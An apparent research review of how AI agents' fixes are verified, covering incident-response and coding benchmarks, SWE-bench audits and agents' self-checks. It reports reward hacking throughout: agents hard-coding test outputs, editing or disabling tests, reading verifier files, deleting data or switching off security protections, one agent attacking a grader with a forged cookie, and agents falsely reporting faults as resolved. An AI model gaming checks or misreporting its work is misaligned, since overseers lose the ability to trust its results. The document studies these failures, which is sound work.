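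DNS faults account for much of the result. They make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them. The best model, GLM, produced valid plans for 182 incidents, which is 60% of the total but 88% of those that didn't involve DNS. As a control, Qi and colleagues ran the correct diagnoses through a fixed lookup table that always restarts the dependency after a DNS fault. The table's action was invalid 40.1% of the time, about as often as GLM's was after a correct diagnosis.

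Across the five models, 68% of invalid plans used the wrong operation, and 30% used a plausible one but left out or misstated a required detail. A human operator might fill in a missing detail, but a program that executes the plan automatically could not.

Qi and colleagues then replayed the plans of one model, Qwen, on a live system. All 146 of its valid plans restored the service's health within the 75-second check. This is good evidence that valid plans work, but the researchers counted a recovery only if they had already labelled the plan valid, so the replay can't show whether any of the 156 invalid plans would also have worked. Checking that would be a more important test of the labels.

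A plan can also be valid in R2Act without being a repair. The list includes adding more copies of a service when its processors are overloaded, and restarting a service after a pod fails. Both can be sensible mitigations, but a 75-second check can't show whether they last. The study measures whether a model picks a suitable action, so its failure rates aren't comparable with those of Incident-Arena.

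In R2Act, agents often paired a correct explanation of the fault with an action that wouldn't remove it. A correct explanation is therefore not enough reason for a company to trust a fix, and the verifier has to test the repair regardless of the diagnosis.

### Gaming or honest error

Most of these failures look like honest mistakes, although none of the experiments measured intent directly. R2Act provides the clearest evidence, because its models often fail even though they have almost no opportunity to game the check. They write a plan from a recorded incident and never interact with the system that scores it.

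Agents in Incident-Arena could have gamed the checks, and Fu and colleagues used four language models as judges to look for signs of this in the transcripts. The judges' ratings varied widely for milder cases, but they put only 0% to 3.2% of trials, depending on the judge, in the most serious class, which covers strategies aimed at passing the checks without making the intended repair. The 782 changes that didn't last make up 26% of all trials. Even using the 3.2% figure and assuming that all of those trials were among the 782, gaming would explain only about one in eight of them. However, the judges may have missed some cases, and a transcript doesn't always show why an agent acted as it did.

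Gaming did occur during the development of Incident-Arena, however. The researchers forgot to include the submission requirements in an early version of a task, and Claude Opus 5 responded by attacking the grader. It disguised a program as ordinary data, forged a cookie and sent the data to the grading pod, which unpacked it and ran the program. The researchers attribute this to their own poorly built environment, and they report that agents often showed signs of frustration when a task was impossible.

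Gao and colleagues looked for risky behaviour in the action logs of 515 attempts. An initial screening picked out commands for a language model to review, and the final list contains 27 of 16,511 commands, spread over 16 attempts. In 22 of the 27, the agent tried to inspect the evaluation, and 19 of these were on the database recovery task. Most listed the verifier's directories or collected its tests. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held the scores, and another downloaded the published reference solution twice. The remaining five commands deleted data or switched off security protections.

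The count of 27 commands is probably too low, because Gao and colleagues kept no complete record of which commands the reviewer had cleared. They disclosed the behaviour but left the affected scores in their results, so a few of the passes may reflect knowledge of the checks.

Both benchmarks were designed to hide their checks, which makes gaming harder. An agent in a company's own systems can usually see the alert it has to clear, and may have permission to change it. So the low rates of gaming in these experiments don't apply to deployments where the agent can access the success signal.

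## Experiments on coding agents: passing the tests without doing the task

In the benchmarks on live systems, the agent could not see the checks. Programmers can usually read and run the tests for their own code, so experiments on coding agents can show what an agent does when it can see how its work will be checked.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

Automated program repair had this problem long before anyone used large language models for it. Early tools changed a faulty program repeatedly until it passed its tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it removes the bug. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined its patches and found correct ones for only two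 of the 105. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch was even plausible, because some acceptance tests had ignored the program's output and checked only that it exited with code 0, which normally means "no error". Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or leaving a function early.

To see how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed, the same researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with better tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches at all, so the tests eliminated the false passes without improving its repairs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a similar pattern for three tools that repair Java programs. Of their 84 patches,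 11 were correct and 61 were incorrect.

GenProg searched for whatever passed, and deleting code that few tests covered was often the easiest way to pass.

### SpecBench: tests the agent can't see

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents write whole programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each of the 30 tasks, the agent gets a written specification, a skeleton of the program and a set of visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. A held-out suite then tests the same features in combination. For a finished program *c*, the measure is

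$$\Delta(c)=s_{\text{val}}(c)-s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*_test the share of held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap.

In one task, the agent must build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. The visible tests check separately whether the database can select data, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may combine all of these in one query, such as one that joins employees to their departments, groups the result by a column from the joined table, and keeps only some of the groups.

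Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. Each feature worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find the columns from the join, so a query that used both failed. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each failure adds about nine points to the gap.

Across about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap widened as programs got larger. The paper's abstract says that it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27, for the 90th percentile, so the gap in a typical run may grow more slowly. Program size also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs (R² = 0.21). Still, the largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points, the maximum possible, on programs over 25,000.

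### Gaming or weak generalisation

Zhao and colleagues write that a gap above zero reflects gaming of the visible tests. Some of their cases clearly fit this explanation. When Codex had to write a C compiler, it produced a lookup table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

The search program that chose among Codex's drafts contributed to that result. It ranked drafts by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table over an earlier draft that was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

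Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Features that worked separately but not together were far more common. They also say that the SQL case is not deliberate reward hacking. An agent that honestly tried to build a good database but lacked the skill to design one would leave the same gap.

Several other results suggest weak generalisation. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger models, despite similar visible scores. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in short programs, and a lack of skill explains it more simply than a greater willingness to cheat. Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could do the work once the tests covered it. But the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task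 and barely changed on several others.

A gap between visible and held-out test scores can appear even in software written under close human supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human guidance, targeting a standard suite of over 900 test programs. On SpecBench's tests, which it had never been optimised for, the compiler scored 97.8% on the visible suite and 83.3% on the held-out one. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so this flaw never caused a test to fail.

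A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the program is good, either. A program that fails both suites has a gap of zero, as did some of the C compilers that didn't work at all. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, which is useful to someone deciding whether to accept the code, but it doesn't show why the score is too high.

More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often widened as the search went on. An earlier version of the study, on speeding up code for graphics processors, found a steeper trend. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved in realistic use by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. This fits the theory that optimising harder for a proxy weakens it, but a gap can also arise without cheating, because a piece of code can get faster without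 speeding up the larger program around it.

### EvilGenie: reading the solutions

Someone has to look at what the agent wrote to separate gaming from honest failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, used 154 hard programming contest problems. It held back about 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and put the rest in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. Language models, the held-out tests and a check for edited files flagged suspicious submissions, and a person then reviewed them.

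Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. On some of these, an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding, which means copying the expected answers into its program.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded tests, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hard-coded tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |
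| Heuristic solution, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The percentages for ambiguous problems are based on four, three and two cases. Four out of nine is consistent with a true rate from about 14% to 79%, so these results are too imprecise to rank the agents by. The evidence that hard-coding was more common on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones is much stronger, because all three agents rarely hard-coded on the unambiguous problems.

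A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, a program might solve small cases correctly and return 0 for every large one. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it could be an agent's best effort. Claude Code gamed 2% of the unambiguous problems if heuristic solutions are excluded, and 23% if they are included.

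The held-out tests identified gaming imperfectly. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed every visible and held-out test. Gabor and colleagues had drawn both sets of tests at random from the same pool, so they had the same gaps. SpecBench avoids some of this problem by using held-out tests of a different kind from the visible ones.

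An evaluator who inspects only passing submissions can also miss attempts at gaming. In at least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded submissions on unambiguous problems, the program failed even the visible tests.

Some changes to the test files were harmless. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in several runs, but only after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up after finishing a task.

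### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by altering the tests of existing problems so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the true test and adds the false one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so every pass counts as cheating.

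ImpossibleBench includes 349 tasks of each kind built from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Later audits have criticised SWE-bench's own tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from shorter contest problems.

Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, changed how the program compares values, or made a function's output depend on what had happened before. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting tasks.

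The rate depended heavily on what the agent was told and allowed to do, as GPT-5's results on conflicting tasks show:

| Change | Type of task | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench bugs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench bugs | 54% | 9% |

The instructions almost eliminated cheating on contest problems but reduced it only modestly on the larger tasks, so a warning that works in a small trial may not work in a real codebase. Giving the agent an option to stop was more effective on the larger tasks. In the standard set-up, the instructions told the agent to stop if a test was wrong, but the surrounding program kept returning failed results and asking for another attempt. Part of the 54% cheating rate may therefore be due to the agent having no practical way to stop.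 The option also cut o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from altering the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. It couldn't stop other ways of cheating, because an agent can write a special case for any test it can read. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

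Some passes may not be cheating. In the one-off version, an agent might believe the test over the description, as a programmer sometimes should. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, although it violated the instructions here. Passing a conflicting task is stronger evidence of cheating, since no legitimate solution can return both 4 and 5 for the same input. But even some of these tasks can be passed legitimately. In a published example, an error message has to match two different names, and a message that mentioned both would pass.

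The two benchmarks' results on contest problems also seem to differ. Gabor and colleagues compare GPT-5's 44% on their ambiguous problems with roughly 0% on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, with similar tools. They suggest that a model is more willing to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one. That is plausible, but ImpossibleBench's strict instructions could explain the difference just as well, and the 44% amounts to only four problems.

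### SWE-Marathon: bypasses that earned no credit

Impossible tasks test what agents do when honest work can't succeed. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming on tasks that are possible but very long. The 20 tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language, would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents had two to ten hours. The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 runs, and no combination solved more than 30%.

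A language model then gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on the record of the run, the submitted files and the verifier's output. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken a step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier. A score of at least 0.85 meant the finished work contained a deliberate bypass. By this standard, agents took a step towards an exploit in 179 runs (13.8%) and submitted a bypass in 132 (10.2%).

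None of the 132 earned any credit. Depending on the task, the verifier checked for tampering with the tests or programming tools, kept some tests sealed until scoring, or looked for a forbidden copy of the original program. Before releasing the benchmark, Desai and colleagues also had agents attack the tasks, and closed 12 loopholes the agents found. The result therefore comes from an unusually well-defended verifier.

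Even that verifier's record of 132 out of 132 is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge had access to the verifier's output, so an alarm may have made it more likely to label a run as a bypass. A bypass that both missed would be recorded as an honest pass. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many exploits they missed, and treat 10.2% as a lower bound. That figure could also be too high, since they report no comparison with human reviewers.

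The records do contain unusually clear signs of intent. In one run, an agent decided after about 25 steps that it couldn't feasibly do the task honestly and switched to a plan for disabling the tests. In another, the agent called a similar plan "a bit of a loophole" in its written reasoning and expressed relief that the grading was automated. Both attempts to bypass the tests failed. Shortcuts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest attempts at the same task.

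### Which agents game, and when

In SWE-Marathon, some models submitted bypasses far more often than others. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agent software may also matter. In an analysis of failed runs on ten of the tasks, gaming accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent software and 24% with another.

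The studies' results conflict on whether more capable models game tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench's gap shrinks as models improve. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. These findings can all be true, because a stronger model writes more general code, which narrows SpecBench's gap, but is also better at finding a way past a test that it can't pass honestly. Gabor and colleagues add that as models improve, gaming may move to harder tasks that a fixed benchmark doesn't contain, rather than decline.

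Agents seem much more likely to cheat when they have no honest way to pass. Hard-coding was rare in EvilGenie unless the tests rejected valid answers, and some agents in SWE-Marathon turned to a bypass after judging the task infeasible. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on the impossible versions of harder bugs and found less, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

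These rates will soon be out of date. The newest models in the four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are older than GPT-6 Astra, which Fu and colleagues tested on live systems, and most of the detailed results come from models released in 2025. The rates for two leading models in the same experiment differed by a factor of 26, so one model's rate is a poor predictor of the next model's. Differences in training are a likely reason, but none of these experiments tested that.

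### From test suites to live signals

An agent that can read a fixed test suite knows the right answers in advance, so it can pass by using a lookup table. This would do little to reduce an order service's error rate, which depends on handling new customer requests. But many monitoring systems check a service by sending the same artificial request every minute. An agent that knew this request could make the service answer it correctly while real orders failed.

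A failure much like SpecBench's most common one can also occur in operations. If a shop's basket service stops sending the right total to the payment service, no customer can complete a purchase, yet the login, basket and payment services can each pass their own health checks. A complete trial purchase would expose this, just as the combined SQL query exposed the faulty database.

A live signal can change even when the code doesn't, while a test normally gives the same result as long as the code and the test stay the same. A pass therefore at least shows that the program handles that input. But a response time can improve because traffic fell, and the leaking order service looks healthy for hours after each restart. An agent can exploit this by choosing when to declare success. It doesn't have to edit a file or inspect the verifier, so its record would contain only ordinary commands, and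 a judge that looks for suspicious actions, as in SWE-Marathon, would find little.

The signal is also harder to hide from an agent that diagnoses a service than from one that writes code. An agent can write code without seeing the final tests, although ImpossibleBench suggests that it will do so less well. But it can hardly diagnose a slow service without seeing the response times. It is more practical to let the agent read an alert but not change it. Like read-only tests, this prevents tampering, but the agent can still make a change that clears the alert without fixing the underlying problem.

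The option to stop may carry over best to incident response. An agent that has to keep retrying an incident it can't fix is in much the same position as GPT-5 was with a contradictory test. Letting it hand the incident to a person without counting that as a failure would remove some of the pressure to find another way to clear the alert. The evidence comes from coding tasks and 2025 models, and the option made much less difference with Claude Opus 4.1.

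## Audits of fixes and scores that had been accepted

In the experiments described so far, researchers designed the tasks and the checks together. An audit takes results that a check has already produced and tests them against a stronger standard. Most audits of agents' work concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the benchmark also includes the developers' fix and the tests that came with it. An agent gets the report and the unfixed code, but not the tests.

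### Running the rest of the tests

SWE-bench judges a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of the developers' tests, except flaky tests and tests of coding style, on the accepted patches from three tools.

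| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

In total, 68 of the 877 accepted patches (7.8%) failed. The paper's abstract gives the figure as a share of "all patches", but the denominator includes only patches that had passed. The ranking of the three tools did not change.

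The developers' tests also have gaps, so Wang and his co-authors built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, because bug reports often leave details open. When the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

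From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. If the 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from bug reports too vague to determine what a correct fix would be.

Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something that had worked before. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy had a check that rejected points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode the check also rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's patch switched the check off in that mode, and the benchmark counted this as a fix. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

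Larger audits did change the rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It identified 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified, and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used even stricter tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%), and the top agent fell to fifth place. New tests can also be faulty, and *SWE-ABS* reports that its own were overfitted on 53 tasks. Its final results include corrections for these.

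### What the maintainers would merge

A project may reject a patch that passes every test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

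METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses that 68% to correct for how much reviewers disagree. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) Averaged over the models, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Dividing the reviewers' acceptance rate by 0.68 narrows the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that reviewers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

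The baseline is only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range there is still a corrected gap, of about 15 to 29 points.

The gap shouldn't be read as a rate of false passes, though, because a badly written patch can still remove the bug. Reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. Most of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 came from patches that would once have failed the tests and now failed only on quality. METR also doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review.

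### Tests that reject correct work

A check can also fail a repair that worked. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024, and had at least six software engineers review each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For a bug in the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

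OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

### How selection shapes the numbers

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. A capable model will keep failing a problem if the tests reject correct solutions, so flawed problems are concentrated in this group. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to the other 362 problems, but the audit does show that at least 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, are flawed. That is well above the estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which was confident that the error rate was between 5% and 10%.

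The selection also made lax tests hard to find, because a task with a lax test is easy to pass and rarely ends up among the failures. Wang's audit, by contrast, covered only accepted patches, so it couldn't find correct patches that the benchmark had rejected. The 7.8% and 59.4% figures don't show that wrongful rejection is the bigger problem, because the first is a share of patches, the second is a share of tasks, and the two groups were selected differently.

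METR examined 31 of the rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because the two measure different things. A task is flawed if its tests would reject a valid solution, even if no agent has ever submitted one. METR's patches were also not a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

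For SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only those received a full review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Any broken tasks among the 445 that nobody reviewed would raise these figures. However, the engineers' count may be too high. They called 87% of the flagged tasks broken, and because they were given no unflagged tasks for comparison, we don't know how often they would call a sound task broken.

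The 30% also combines tasks that wrongly fail correct work with tasks that wrongly pass incorrect work. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main issue engineers chose most often was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. The agents put this share at 4.1%. OpenAI reports that the best score had risen to 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those passes could come from lax tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original fix.

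### Two definitions of a correct recovery

Audits of operational work are rarer than audits of code. The closest example concerns CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network where a team of software agents defends against a scripted intruder. One of the defenders' actions, Restore, wipes a machine and reinstalls it from a clean copy. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) scored the Restores carried out by KEEP, a published defender, by two definitions of a correct recovery.

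A Restore is correct under the first definition if the intruder was really on the machine just before the action finished, and under the second if the defender's own observations had flagged the machine since its last cleaning. Of KEEP's Restores, 45.6% were correct under the first definition and 71.6% under the second.

The difference arises because flags are poor evidence of an intruder. The simulator produces false alarms by design, and a flag stays in place until a defender cleans the machine. In runs with a more aggressive intruder, the intruder was present on flagged machines 27.9% of the time, compared with 20.1% for all the defenders' machines. A defender that cleans slowly also accumulates flags, so more of its later Restores will count as correct.

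Rice and his co-authors built the second definition themselves, modelling it on how another defender stores its alerts, and no published results use it. They say the 71.6% may be somewhat too high, because their reconstruction can mistake traces of the defender's own last action for evidence. The comparison therefore shows how much the choice of definition can change a result, but it isn't evidence that earlier papers exaggerated their results.

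The auditors also made a mistake in their first version, which compared each Restore with the machine's state after the action. By then, a successful Restore had removed the intruder, so every success counted as an error and KEEP's accuracy came out below 1%. A verifier needs the state before an action to check whether it was necessary, and the state afterward to check whether it worked.

A separate problem is that the benchmark's overall score deducts a point for every Restore a defender requests, even when the simulator discards the request because the agent is still busy. The challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule that restores machines on which the intruder is present. When the rule sent requests without waiting for the agent to be free, it scored 333 points below KEEP, which averages about −187. When it waited, it scored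 about the same as KEEP. Both versions carried out identical actions in all 100 simulated episodes, so the 327-point difference between their scores came entirely from discarded requests.

### What happens to merged changes

Outside benchmarks, a project accepts an agent's code by merging it. That can be a weak check, since one study of agents' pull requests found that 61.4% had no recorded human review. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged changes by five coding agents for 30 days each. After 22.9% of them, someone merged a fix that touched one of the same files. But a shared file is weak evidence that the fix corrected the earlier change, and the researchers confirmed that it did in only 4.5% of cases. They confirmed most of these with a language model that they had checked against human labels.

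Over the same period, the confirmed rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's. The 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small.

These rates are much lower than the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimate for accepted patches, but they include only problems that somebody noticed and repaired within a month. They exclude fixes made in other files, and they include a reverted change only if the dataset labels the reversal as a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their figures as minimums. The sample covers new features as well as repairs, and it ends in July 2025, so it predates the current models.

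Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. This fits the earlier arithmetic on retries, but harder tasks would produce the same pattern, because they take more steps and are easier to get wrong.

How long code survives before someone changes it is a poor measure of repair quality, because people change code for many reasons other than faults. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also found that whether agent code is changed sooner than human code can depend on the method of analysis. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 reasonable analyses showed its code being changed sooner when every line counted as independent evidence. Only three did when the analyses accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

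Rejection is also an unreliable sign of failure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes by agents and found a technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate submission, and 33.1% had too little evidence to determine the cause. A company that counted every rejection as a failed fix could overstate its agents' failures by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, depending on how many of the unclear cases were technical failures.

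### Incidents, tickets and returning customers

The available field data on live services mostly describe incidents in general and don't separate out repairs by AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents in Microsoft's services, but only 7.6% of fixes were code changes. Even if every code change corrected a code bug, engineers would have closed about two-thirds of the bug-related incidents some other way. Many of these other fixes were probably sensible mitigations, and someone may have corrected the code later.

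*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) looked at a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. This figure doesn't concern fixes by AI agents, but it suggests that a verifier for that service would need to watch for weeks to catch most recurrences. Many of the products described earlier certify a fix within an hour or a day.

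None of these studies tracks an agent's operational work after it has been certified as complete. They don't count reopened tickets, outages that recur after an automated repair, or customers who return after a "resolved" conversation. The lack of independent data on these outcomes is the main gap in the field evidence, because such data would test the signals that vendors use.

### From an error rate to a cause

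An audit can estimate how much accepted work is wrong, at least for the agents and tasks it samples, but it usually can't establish why. CodeStory's patch for SymPy would look the same whether the tool had misunderstood the bug or had taken the quickest way to stop the error message. SWE-bench hides its tests, so the tool couldn't have written the patch to fit them. That makes an honest mistake more likely but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

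OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from Django's release notes that a parameter with this name had appeared around version 4.1, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The patch alone could have looked like a good guess, but the reasoning showed that the model had used knowledge of the real fix, which it must have picked up in training.

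## Tests of agents' self-checks and of model judges

An audit takes skilled people or better tests, and it usually happens long after someone has accepted the work. Two easier checks are available as soon as an agent stops. The agent can test its own result, or a second language model can read the record of the run and judge it.

### How far to trust an agent's own check

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often a solution is right when the agent's own check finds nothing wrong. They ran ten models three times each on 89 command-line tasks, such as completing a mathematical proof so that it compiles. Three language models then read the record of each run, marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the agent's next check. The researchers replayed each run up to that point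 in a fresh environment and applied the benchmark's official tests.

Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, so they didn't need a reminder to check. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was right 52% of the time, compared with 32% for all first solutions. A check that found an error was much better evidence, because the solution was wrong in 93% of those cases.

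| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions the check exposed | Solutions that were right when the check found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passes were half as reliable because it made many more errors. A pass from any imperfect check is less reliable when there are more errors to catch. GPT-5.5's mistakes may also be harder to catch, since a strong model rarely makes obvious ones.

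The 52% applies to work at the first check. Agents often kept working after that, and by the end of the run 57% of their solutions were right. Luo and colleagues also counted very narrow checks as passes, such as confirming that a file exists, so part of the problem is how little some agents tested. Agents fixed 49% of the errors they had exposed, ranging from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2.

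The study addressed the problem through training rather than a better prompt. A small model worked until it had a complete solution, then GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair that solution. The researchers trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. This raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 10 to 17 percentage points, which was 4 to 9 points more than training them on complete runs by GLM-5.2. Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions and the rest from what the model did afterwards. The higher success rates don't by themselves show that a passing self-check became more trustworthy.

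### A test write that happened to succeed

A sensible check can mislead an agent if it runs at the wrong moment. In a side experiment to Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a process the agent couldn't reach reintroduced a database fault about once a second. No repair could last, and the agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

Agents reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each report followed a test write to the database that succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues interpret the reports as overconfidence rather than deceit, because the agents hadn't seen the fault persist and then denied it. On the unaltered task, agents repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair in all 17 runs.

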